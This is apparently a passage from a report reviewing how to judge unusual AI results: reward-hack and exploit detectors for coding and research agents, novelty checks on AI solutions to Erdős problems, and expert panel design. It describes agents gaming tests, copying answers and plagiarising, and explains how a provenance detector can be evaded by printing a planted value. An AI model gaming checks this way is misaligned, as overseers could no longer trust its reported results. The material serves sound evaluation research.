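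The developers classified an average of 30 percent of attempts as exploits, including 18 percent that passed the correctness tests. Only 1 to 5 percent also met the 95 percent speed requirement. The developers tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of patches it had flagged as exploits. This would have exposed many false alarms, but they don't report a false-alarm rate, and checking only flagged patches cannot reveal exploits the detector missed.

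Two of their examples show why a patch's difference from the expert's is a poor basis for judging it. In the first, a program selects rows from a table, which is much faster if the row numbers are consecutive. The expert's patch checks every number, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's checks only the first, middle and last. This shortcut fails for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, though it could pass for an elegant simplification. The three numbers it checks match those of a consecutive list, so the program returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The developers call this an exploit, though it could also be an honest error. The patch is invalid either way, and a reviewer can show this with that one input, without mentioning the expert's patch.

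The second example, in which GPT-5 had to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a library for numerical computing, is harder. For one type of low-precision number, it calculated the answers in advance and stored them in a table. Programmers have long used tables to speed up calculations, and this one covers every number of that type because there are only 65,536. The developers object that the patch replaces NumPy's public function with a wrapper that speeds up only the case some tests use and loses other normal behaviour. That is a good objection if users need the lost behaviour. It would be a mistake to reject the patch just for using a table, because that would also rule out a careful version of the same idea.

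### Tracing each answer to its source

Another approach is to ignore whether the method looks normal and ask only where the answer came from. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, do this for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Their system uses the reference answer, which the agent never saw, to pick out the important values in the agent's output. It then searches the saved run for each value and gives it one of four labels:

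| Label | Where the value appears |
|---|---|
| Derived | In the output of a command that the agent ran |
| Given | In the prompt or in a file that the agent read |
| Typed | In text that the agent wrote by hand |
| Ungrounded | Nowhere in the run |

A bad label isn't proof of an exploit. For example, a program may calculate a value and write it to a file without printing it, and the system counts that as real work. The system also searches the agent's messages for admissions of copying or making up results, but it counts an admission only if a value also lacks a legitimate source.

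Cases that remain unclear go to GPT-5.5, which votes three times. It is given the prompt, the suspicious values, and the agent's words and code, and it judges whether the task required the agent to compute the value. If the task allowed a direct answer, the value is fine. The system marks a run as "gamed" only on a strict majority vote, and a split vote clears it. Sediqin and colleagues chose this rule because they would rather miss a cheat than flag an honest run.

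In one example, an agent was supposed to calculate a value for a clinical genetics task, but it copied the value from the prompt. It still got full marks, and the benchmark's grading program gave the same score when the researchers ran it again.

The number of tasks on which the system marked a model's run as gamed ranged from 10 of 97 for Claude Opus 5 to 49 of 97 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For two of the five models, the researchers checked every such verdict by hand, 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found all 63 correct. All 24 such verdicts on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, were also correct. This is strong evidence that the system rarely marks honest runs as gamed, though the researchers were checking their own system's verdicts and the paper does not mention an independent check.

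To find out what the system misses, the researchers planted the reference value in runs it had cleared. The system caught 36 of 38 cases when they left the value without a source, but only 2 of 45 when they had the agent's code write it.

The second result is a serious weakness. All 45 runs contained a planted value that the system should have flagged, so the result is not a false-alarm rate. A program that does little more than print 17.3 makes the value look derived, because 17.3 then appears as the output of a command. Any agent can do this, and one trained against such a detector would probably learn to. The good result for ungrounded values therefore applies to agents that are not trying to get past the check or don't know how it works.

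For original work, provenance tracing has a big advantage over comparison with a reference solution because it uses the reference answer but not the reference method. An agent that calculates the right value by a bizarre method gets the same label as one that follows the textbook.

It could still reject one kind of unconventional solution. Suppose a task seems to need a long simulation, but the agent notices a symmetry, works out the answer in a few lines of reasoning and types it into the file. The value never appears in the output of a command, so the solution passes only if the judge accepts the reasoning as a computation. The task's author could prevent this problem by stating whether a written derivation is acceptable.

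The method also needs a known answer, which someone searching for a new result doesn't have. It works less well when the submission is a program, because there may be few answer values to trace. Sediqin and colleagues note that their Terminal-Bench figures don't cover code written only to pass the tests.

Provenance is one of four checks in their system. The others rerun the grading program, compare the agent's claims with what happened, and repeat the task five times to see whether the score is stable. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam cleared all four. This figure helps in judging whether an agent is reliable, but the stability check is the wrong test for a single result. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of 180 recorded passes changed between pass and fail across the five runs. A correct program is still correct if the agent would write it only once in five attempts, and original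 solutions may well come from such lucky runs more often than ordinary solutions do.

### Comparing attempts side by side

Reviewers can also compare transcripts with each other. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They used TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts that Claude Opus 4.5 generated and software engineers reviewed. Of these, 268 contain an exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45 percent when it read transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it read them in groups.

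This "detection rate" is not the share of exploits that the model found. It is based on the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are exploits, and *recall*, the share of exploits that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers use macro F1, which is normally the average of the scores for the two classes, exploit and no exploit. Flipping a coin would score about 50 percent on a set divided this evenly, so 45 percent is very poor and 63 percent is modest. Claude Opus 4.5 scored badly on single transcripts because it missed a great many exploits, although it raised no false alarms. Reading ten transcripts at a time raised its score by 34 percentage points.

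Comparison probably helps because it shows the reviewer what ordinary work looks like. Deshpande and colleagues treat exploits as anomalies, and the models got better at identifying the type of exploit as the share of honest transcripts in a group rose from 25 to 90 percent.

Suppose ten agents attempt the same task, and nine use the standard method while one finds a shorter method that nobody has seen. The new solution has fewer steps, skips work that the others did and may get a better score, but the same is true of many exploits. A reviewer looking for anomalies has good reason to flag it, and it stands out more when the other nine attempts are more alike.

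TRACE can't measure how often this would happen. To create the honest transcripts, the researchers took particular exploits and wrote scenarios in which the exploit was absent, but a reader would have to think hard to notice that. These transcripts are good tests of whether a reviewer overreacts to suspicious-looking work, but they aren't original solutions. TRACE's transcripts also come from separate scenarios in more than 37 areas of engineering, so the groups apparently mixed unrelated tasks. The researchers expect training systems to compare attempts at the same task, where an original method would probably stand out much more.

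The evidence on false alarms is also weaker than it looks. Only 3.5 percent of the honest transcripts, about nine, were "unanimously flagged as hacks", but that figure excludes transcripts that only some models flagged. The three best models agreed on 90.9 percent of transcripts even though their detection scores were low, which suggests that they share many mistakes and that voting among them would help less than one might hope.

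The danger is greatest in training. A new valid method is rarest when it first appears, so a system that withheld reward from unusual attempts would penalise the method before it could spread. If an exploit had already spread to most of the group, the same system would treat it as normal and might penalise the one honest attempt.

Comparison is much safer when it is used to choose which transcripts to examine. The evaluator can then run an unusual attempt on new inputs alongside the others. If it gives correct results and broke no rule, its unusual method is no reason to reject it. Researchers could also measure the risk directly by adding known original solutions to groups of ordinary ones and counting how many of the original ones the reviewer flags. Hodjat's solution with too few rules would be a good one to include.

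### Finding the exploit in a long transcript

The transcripts in TRACE average about 26 messages, but an agent doing research can issue hundreds of commands. To test whether models can find exploits in records this long, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built HackBench at Meta from 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine learning research. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of an exploit.

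The exploits in 41 of the transcripts occurred naturally. To make the other 128, the researchers had a model insert an exploit into a real transcript and change the later output to match. In one type of exploit, an agent adds the test data to its training data. In another, it reports its best result when the task asked for the final one. The commands are numbered, and the reviewer must return the numbers of those that make up the exploit.

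| Reviewer | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 33.0 |

Li and colleagues calculate each measure separately for every transcript and then average them, so the F1 column doesn't follow from the other two.

Even the best reviewer misses a lot, but these scores are less bad than they may seem. If a transcript contains one exploit command and the reviewer returns that command and one innocent one, its F1 for that transcript is only 67, yet a person checking both commands would find the exploit almost immediately. A reviewer with this score could save people a great deal of reading by showing them where to look, though it would be far less suitable for giving automatic verdicts.

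Every transcript in HackBench contains an exploit, so the benchmark does not show how often a reviewer would accuse an honest agent. The reviewers' imperfect precision means that they also flagged innocent commands, but only in runs that contained an exploit. On a completely honest run, a reviewer could flag nothing, or it could flag the strangest command. The rate of false accusations on honest runs matters more than precision to anyone worried about rejecting original work, and measuring it would require adding honest transcripts to the benchmark.

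The natural exploits may also be easier than average to detect. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen the transcripts for candidates, so any exploit it missed would not be in the set. The inserted exploits avoid that problem, but a model wrote them, so they may differ from what agents do on their own.

The results for HackBench are much worse than those for the short contest programs in EvilGenie, where a model judge missed almost nothing. Two likely reasons are length and the need for the reviewer to understand the research. For example, using a smaller model than the instructions specify may be cheating in one task and a sensible way to save resources in another, but the command looks the same in both.

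A model's own explanation of how it got a result may be unreliable, but detectors can depend on it heavily. When Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, removed the agents' written reasoning from the transcripts, the share of exploits their detector caught fell from 83 to 9 percent, with the false-alarm rate held at 5 percent.

Some cases need an expert in the task. Li and colleagues mention METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. Some agents froze parts of the model, and some stopped training the moment it reached the target. Both save time, which is the goal of the contest. The transcripts showed what the agents had done, but METR still needed the contest's maintainer to separate fragile gains from legitimate improvements.

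## Establishing that a correct result is new and answers the intended question

A correct result may answer the wrong question or repeat a result published decades ago. Checking the proof reveals neither problem, and an honest transcript does not rule them out. The best evidence on how often these problems occur comes from Thomas Bloom's website, which lists more than a thousand of Paul Erdős's questions and labels each one open or solved.

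### From 700 open problems to four new results

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind spent a week running Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they reviewed its answers:

1. Aletheia's built-in verifier, which reads arguments in ordinary language, judged 212 answers potentially correct.
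2. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly discarded wrong answers and left 27 candidates. They accepted noisier judgements in return for speed.
3. The team's own specialists examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.
4. The team sent the remaining solutions privately to more experts, published them, and revised its claims when readers responded.

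The reviewers could not settle 12 of the 212 answers, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. They graded the other 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct but off target | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and on target | 13 | 6.5% |

Only four of the 13 seem to be new, and two of those settle only part of a problem. In four other cases Aletheia worked out a solution that people later found in the literature, and in the remaining five it identified a published solution itself.

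Of the 63 correct answers, 50 addressed a different question from the one Erdős intended. Most often, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Other questions were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers, which made them too easy.

A proof checker would have caught the 137 flawed answers, but an answer to a misread question can still have a valid formal proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents software for turning research papers into formal proofs, is therefore only partly right when it argues, citing the 6.5 percent figure, that a complete Lean proof closes the gap. Someone who knew the site's definitions could have written formal statements that prevented some of the misreadings, so Feng and colleagues go slightly too far the other way when they write that formal verification cannot help with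 misread questions.

Mathematicians sometimes disagreed even about whether a solution was correct. Five of them graded the original solution to problem 1051, which is about whether certain infinite sums are irrational. The solution justified one important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". Four graders accepted this, but the fifth considered it too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses a solution from a different run.

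The study gives no estimate of false rejections. People did not review the 488 answers that Aletheia's verifier had set aside, and the quick review by non-specialists may have rejected some good solutions too. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since December 2025, so the share of flawed answers is probably out of date. The difficulties with wording and earlier literature depend more on the list of problems than on the system, and are likely to persist for any list of obscure questions.

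### Why the literature search took longest

Checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question took longer than any other step. The team once counted nine new results. It published the paper in January 2026 with five, then revised the count to four in February, when it reclassified a solution to part of problem 935 as a rediscovery. All the reductions came from checking the literature, not from finding mathematical errors.

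Unlike checking a proof, searching for an earlier solution has no definite end if nothing turns up. "Open" on Bloom's site means little more than that a professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and did not find one. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), note that Erdős's questions are scattered across many disorganised sources, and that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

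Earlier solutions can be hard to recognise because they use different terms. In problem 1089, Erdős asked how many points guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. Other mathematicians had studied the largest set of points with at most *s* different distances. The two questions are equivalent because, when *s* is *n* − 1, the first answer is one more than the second. Two of those mathematicians had settled Erdős's question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing he had asked it.

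Some earlier solutions were in places where few researchers would look. Problem 397 was essentially a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, which one forum user had called "too easy". A 2014 blog post contained most of the solution to problem 659.

Problem 333 shows how quickly a false claim of novelty can spread. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated solution on Christmas morning in 2025, believing it was the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that a 1977 paper by Erdős had already resolved the problem. Feng's team knew about that paper because Aletheia had found it.

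Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians' own results very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. They suspect this is so common among AI solutions to Erdős problems because many of these solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. They also think it plausible that people had already found the solutions that still seem new but didn't think them worth publishing. The count of four is therefore best read as an upper limit.

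### Problem 75, where Erdős misstated his own question

Problem 75 concerns graphs, which consist of points with some pairs joined. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed so that joined points have different colours. Erdős asked whether a graph could have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable number, even if all its large finite pieces contain many points with no two joined. Specifically, for every ε > 0, any large enough piece with *n* points must contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no two joined.

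Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, but in which any finite piece needing *k* colours, for *k* of at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A large piece with *n* points therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour provides at least

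n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3)

unjoined points, which exceeds n^(1−ε) once *n* is large. The argument is correct and answers the question on the website.

Another internal model solved a stronger version that Erdős had also suggested. The reviewers then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper that Erdős had co-written. They could not tell from the logs whether the model had copied or rediscovered the argument.

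After consulting outside experts, the team learned that the question on the website was not the intended one. Bloom's site had accurately copied it from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it. He had stated it correctly in the 1982 paper and in another 1995 paper. In the corrected wording that Feng and colleagues give for the stronger version, the graph may have only ℵ₁ points in total. The graph in the model's solution has more, so the solution does not answer the corrected question.

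To prevent this mistake, somebody had to compare several papers and know the subject well enough to see which version of the question made sense. Copying the question carefully from a paper by its author was not enough.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a benchmark built partly from open problems. When a proof checker accepts a solution to one of these problems, the benchmark's creators assume that an error in the problem's statement is more likely than a real discovery, so they review the result before claiming one. This assumption will become less reliable as AI systems solve more open problems, but the review is still sensible because a false announcement would do far more harm than an unnecessary review.

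### Problem 728 and its missing condition

The website's wording of problem 728 allowed trivial answers. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers for which a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. If *a* and *b* both equal *n*, the two products are identical and the gap is *n*, which is large but uninteresting. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a formal version of the question, excludes such answers by requiring the gap to lie between two constant multiples of log n.

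*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how the site's users dealt with the ambiguity. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a proof he had obtained by giving an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro to Aristotle, a system that writes formal proofs. The proof resolved one reading of the problem, but the other users decided this was only a partial result and agreed on the reading they considered correct. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

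The users agreed on the question before they had the final proof, so nobody could choose an interpretation to suit the proof. They also checked who had contributed what. Barreto explained that the second proof did not rely on a person's mathematical observation, as some had thought. KoishiChan, a user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one.

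The proof is still closely related to earlier work. It takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which turns the question into whether one binomial coefficient divides another:

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

A classical theorem says that the number of times a prime *p* divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. The proof therefore looks for an *m* that has many large digits in base *p*, which force carries, and for which none of the next *k* numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of *p*. A counting argument shows that a single *m* meets both conditions for all the relevant primes.

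Carl Pomerance had used carries in a similar way in a 2015 paper. When users of the site asked him about the new proof, he replied that his argument could probably be modified to give a similar result, and he soon wrote a note doing so. His paper considered a single factor *m* + *k* with *k* fixed, whereas the new proof handles a product of factors and lets *k* grow. As far as anyone knows, the AI system was therefore the first to answer the repaired question, but its method was not a big departure from earlier work.

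### Two unexpected methods that were real

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced mathematical training, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the question about primitive sets from the start of this report. For a primitive set, in which no number divides another, Erdős studied the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a. He conjectured that the largest possible sum approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. The forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, posted by pr337h4m, reproduces the prompt, which included an instruction not to search the internet. The model worked for about 80 minutes.

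Price sent the result to Barreto, who alerted experts. One of them was Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis and then got stuck on this one. According to Scientific American, Lichtman thought the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao then shortened the proof.

The proof uses a random walk among whole numbers, with probabilities based on a standard function from number theory. For any two numbers on the walk, one divides the other. The walk can therefore visit a primitive set, in which no number divides another, at most once, and this gives a way to bound the set's sum. People who had worked on the problem had all started with the same few steps and had never tried this approach.

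Lichtman and Tao had good reasons to believe the method was valid and new to the problem. They understood the argument well enough to rewrite it, and Lichtman knew from experience what others had tried. The resulting paper also applies the method to the conjecture from Lichtman's thesis, whose answer was already known, and to another of Erdős's problems. *LeanMarathon* reports formal proofs of all three results.

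The unit distance problem was much more famous. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number never grows faster than n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant *C*, which is only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample using algebraic number theory. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the number theorist Arul Shankar said the proof shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas".

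OpenAI published the result with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed the proof and gave a simpler version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had written the proof, he would have recommended it to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation".

OpenAI released these assessments itself, so what other mathematicians did next also matters. According to Quanta Magazine, they substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Mathematicians building on a proof in this way would probably notice a serious mistake.

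Novelty was also easier to establish than for the obscure problems in Feng's study. Many papers had discussed the unit distance problem, and most experts believed the conjecture, so an earlier counterexample would almost certainly have been well known. There was also little doubt about the intended question.

### Novelty as a matter of degree

A result can be the first answer to a question without containing a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. They build on Tao's description of a spectrum, where a model at one end reproduces a published solution from its training data and, towards the other end, combines known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research.

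The cases in this section lie at different points on that spectrum:

| Problem | Closest earlier work | What the AI system added |
|---|---|---|
| 705 | A published theorem that answers the question directly | Nothing |
| 397 | A nearly identical competition question | Nothing, though it may have found the solution independently |
| 652 | A theorem that gives the answer in a few steps | The link between the theorem and the question |
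| 728 | Pomerance's work on carries | The first explicit answer to the repaired question |
| 1196 (primitive sets) | A formula well known in related areas | A new way to approach this kind of problem |
| 90 (unit distance) | Tools from algebraic number theory | The first successful use of them on this problem, disproving the conjecture |

An evaluator should say which part of a result is new instead of calling the whole result new or old. "Nobody had answered this question before" is a much weaker claim than "nobody had used this method here before". Feng and colleagues make this distinction in their paper, saying that none of their four new results would merit a research paper individually and that some are at the level of student exercises.

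The opposite mistake is to dismiss a result because something similar exists. The blog post on problem 659 left out one of the cases needed for a full solution. For problem 281, an AI system's solution turned out to be redundant, but its proof differed from the published one, and a new proof of a known result can be valuable. Before calling something a rediscovery, the evaluator should check that the earlier work proves the whole result and compare the two arguments.

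### Copying without credit

A rediscovery may be independent, or the model may have reproduced a solution it encountered in training, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's logs to check that it had not taken its solutions directly from the earlier publications. It had never opened the blog post for problem 659 or the 1981 paper for problem 1089. However, while working on problem 1089 it repeatedly mentioned the sequel to the 1981 paper, and the team thinks copying is very likely in that case.

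Logs can record that a model opened a document, but not what it remembers from training. Similarly, Price's instruction not to search the internet doesn't prevent the model from using solutions it may have memorised. A model's citations are also an unreliable guide to its sources. In its solution to problem 652, Aletheia credited a 1992 theorem that the reviewers could not find. They found a similar theorem from 1998, but it had different exponents.

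The problem also arises outside mathematics. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledging it. Automated plagiarism detectors were poor at finding such cases, presumably because the ideas had been reworded. With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent, and it may differ for newer systems.

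These experts had to look for similar work, which is a different task from rating how new an idea seems. An expert who doesn't know the source of an idea may honestly rate it as original. Asking for the closest earlier paper makes the expert search and gives others something specific to check.

AI-generated solutions can also be copied once they are public. In the part of *OpenFrontiers* that tests whether models can rediscover recent results, 55 of the 110 problems have solutions whose key mathematics is credited to an AI system. A later model from the same company may in effect already have the answer. The benchmark therefore excludes, for each model, the problems this may affect, and its main test does not let models look anything up.

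### A procedure for checking intent and novelty

The following steps apply once an evaluator has good reason to think that a result is correct:

1. Recover the intended question. Find every place where its author stated it, compare the wordings, and look for trivial answers that the wording allows.
2. Search the literature in several vocabularies. Look for the central construction and the key intermediate results as well as the question itself, and include theses, blogs and competition problems.
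3. Ask specialists, starting with whoever wrote the closest earlier work. Ask them what the result most resembles and whether it answers a question that people in the field care about.
4. Inspect the transcript for copying. Record which sources the system opened or mentioned, and don't treat a clean transcript as proof of independence.
5. Publish the failures too, along with the number of attempts and a description of the literature search. Correct the claim if somebody finds earlier work.

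Evaluators can do part of the first step in advance by giving the AI system the right definitions. This would probably have spared Feng's reviewers many of the 50 off-target answers. Evaluators should also look for trivial answers, which is quick, before anyone spends days reading a long proof.

Language models can help search for earlier solutions. In *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by finding existing solutions. People can overlook even their own work. For a test of AI systems, the mathematician Martin Hairer contributed a problem that was supposed to have no published answer, but he had forgotten a partial proof in an archived copy of his own website.

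Publishing failures lets readers estimate how often an AI system succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems a system attempted. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues emphasised their full figures. Readers who saw only the 13 good answers would not have known that reviewers had graded 187 others as wrong or as not answering the intended question, or how much work the grading took.

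Few evaluators will have enough specialists to follow every step for every result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians around the world were still trying to digest them the following month. It makes sense to search for earlier work automatically and reserve specialists for results that somebody wants to build on or announce as discoveries. The others can keep a provisional label, such as "correct, no earlier solution found", with a note on how thorough the search was.

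## Organising expert panels for unconventional results

When an unusual AI result matters, a few specialists usually judge it. The organiser has to decide what these reviewers see, what they are asked and how to combine their opinions. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from research funding competitions, where researchers can see which proposals a panel funded but rarely whether the panel was right. A recent series of tests on AI-written proofs comes much closer to measuring whether reviewers are right.

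### Whether reviewers see one another's scores

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments inside real grant competitions at a research university. In total, 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects, producing 761 evaluations that led to more than $250,000 in awards. The evaluators saw other reviewers' scores and could then change their own. The experimenters controlled whether those other scores were higher or lower.

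Evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. The experimenters decided who saw low scores, so differences in project quality can't explain this. Evaluators' written reasons suggest that they looked harder for weaknesses after seeing low scores. According to a blog post by Roberto, those who saw neutral or higher scores wrote shorter comments that focused more on confidence in their own judgement or consistency with the other reviewers.

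This matters most for work that divides reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give an ordinary project 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and an unusual one 9, 8 and 4, so both average 7. The reviewers then see each other's scores. Anyone who scored a project above the average of the other two lowers their score halfway towards that average, and everyone else keeps theirs. The ordinary project still averages 7, but the unusual one's scores become 7.5, 7.25 and 4, which average 6.25. Real reviewers are less one-sided, but any asymmetry of this kind lowers a project's average more when its reviewers disagree more.

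The asymmetry is sometimes justified. If one reviewer finds a counterexample to a proof, the others should change their minds, however much they liked the proof. But they can't tell from a low score alone whether anyone has found one. So it seems sensible for reviewers to commit to a verdict in writing first, then exchange specific objections instead of scores. Lane and colleagues' result is a good reason to try this, though it shows how scores changed, not whether the revised scores were more accurate.

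### Averaging scores or rewarding disagreement

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), two to five assigned reviewers study an application and share preliminary scores, a panel of about twenty discusses it, and everyone on the panel then scores it. The NIH ranks applications by their average score and mostly funds them in order until the money runs out. A proposal that everyone considers good will therefore beat one that half the panel considers brilliant and the other half considers hopeless.

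Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants whether they would fund projects this way. In each of four rounds, participants saw the titles and abstracts of four real projects, with 30 invented reviewer scores for each, and ranked the projects for funding. The experimenters assigned the scores at random to separate the effect of the average score from the effect of the spread in scores.

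Participants liked disagreement. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance. On a nine-point scale where 9 is best, this amounts to ranking projects by

average + 0.1 × variance

A project that everyone rates 7 has a value of 7. If half the reviewers rate a project 9 and the other half rate it 4, its average is 6.5 and its variance is 6.25, so its value is about 7.1 and it ranks slightly above the first project.

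Researchers who worked close to a project's topic liked disagreement among its reviewers more than outsiders did. This is somewhat surprising, since specialists scored proposals more harshly in Boudreau's medical competition, but the findings are compatible because these researchers were deciding what to do with other people's scores. A specialist may know that colleagues are often divided over good ideas. Participants whose budgets shrank tended to cut the divisive projects, but those who received more money were not especially likely to add them.

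Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of real and simulated review scores. On average, the full sample's preferences changed 5 percent of funding decisions, and those of the researchers closest to each topic changed 10 percent. Nobody knows whether the changed decisions would be better, because the experiment measured what scientists say they would fund. Carson and colleagues note that a proper test would randomly assign applications to different rules and follow the results for years.

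Small panels also give unreliable estimates of how much reviewers disagree. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of an estimated variance is the true variance multiplied by √(2/(n − 1)), where *n* is the number of reviewers. That is about a quarter of the true variance with 30 reviewers, but as large as the true variance with three. With only three reviewers, a bonus for disagreement would therefore mostly reward submissions that happened to get one eccentric reviewer.

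For AI results, the right rule for combining reviewers' scores depends on what the reviewers disagree about. High variance may be a good sign when they disagree about whether a valid method will prove useful. But if they disagree about whether a proof is correct, at least one of them is wrong, and someone should find out which, because neither averaging the scores nor adding a bonus for variance will settle it.

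### Who sits on the panel and how much they read

*Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) examines how an international engineering consultancy chose its own research projects. The data cover all 556 applications from 2006 to 2008, including the rejected ones. Eight panels, each with a chair and at least three other members, decided what share of the requested money to award. The researchers measured novelty using a company directory in which 3,131 employees had described their expertise.

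Some novelty increased the share of the money a project received, but too much reduced it. One panel member said the most difficult conversations were about things the firm did not already do, and reported feeling more negative about projects "too far from what we do" than about futuristic ones.

Criscuolo and colleagues argue that three features of a panel shift how much novelty it will tolerate:

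- **Workload.** A panel with a lot to read has less attention for each project, and unfamiliar projects need the most.
- **Range of expertise.** A varied panel is more likely to include somebody who understands at least part of an unusual project.
- **Location.** Members are more generous to an applicant who works in the same office.

ESMT Berlin, the business school where one of the researchers works, also describes the firm's selection process as biased and points to the composition and workload of its panels.

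The third feature shows why a greater willingness to fund novelty is not enough. Criscuolo and colleagues expect people to overestimate the merits of a colleague's proposal and underestimate its problems, so a shared office would help good and bad novel projects alike. The study measured the money awarded, not how the projects turned out, so it can't show whether a varied panel is better at recognising good unusual work or just more lenient.

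The argument about workload is probably the most useful one for AI oversight, because AI systems can produce far more than specialists can read. Even without knowing the exact size of the effect, an evaluator can limit how many results each reviewer gets and leave the rest unjudged, which is better than having tired reviewers reject whatever takes longest to understand.

### Separate marks for soundness, novelty and importance

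A single overall grade can hide which question a reviewer was answering. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that journals implicitly ask a mathematics referee five questions, including whether a paper is correct and whether its exposition is adequate. A proof assistant such as Lean settles one of the five and part of another. When AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, for example, a computer checked the proof against an agreed formal statement before anyone had a complete human-readable proof. The proof would get full marks for correctness and very poor marks for exposition, and an average of the two would be useless.

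Scoring each criterion separately doesn't help much if the decision still depends on an overall impression. NIH reviewers score each application on five criteria. Significance and innovation are supposed to capture its importance, while approach, investigator and environment capture whether it is likely to succeed. Reviewers also give an overall score, which they are told not to calculate as a sum of the others, and the ranking uses only this score. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, a specific risk made the innovation rating count for less in reviewers' overall scores, so a reviewer may rate a proposal as highly innovative and still give it a poor overall score.

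For AI results, it would make more sense to judge soundness as pass or fail, and to use novelty and importance only to decide what to do with results that pass. A reviewer could then record that a proof seems strange without affecting the verdict on its correctness. This is reasonable, but no experiment described here compares the accuracy of panels that give separate marks with that of panels that give one grade.

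### Champions and lotteries

Some reformers want to let one enthusiastic reviewer, often called a champion, overrule the doubts of the others. Criscuolo and colleagues cite older theoretical work on the trade-off between requiring several people to approve in turn, which reduces false acceptances, and letting any one of them approve, which reduces false rejections.

A calculation shows how large the trade-off can be. Suppose 20 percent of submissions are valid, and each of three reviewers accepts 80 percent of valid submissions and 20 percent of invalid ones. Suppose also, generously, that the reviewers judge independently and share no blind spots.

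| Rule | Valid submissions accepted | Invalid submissions accepted | Share of accepted submissions that are valid |
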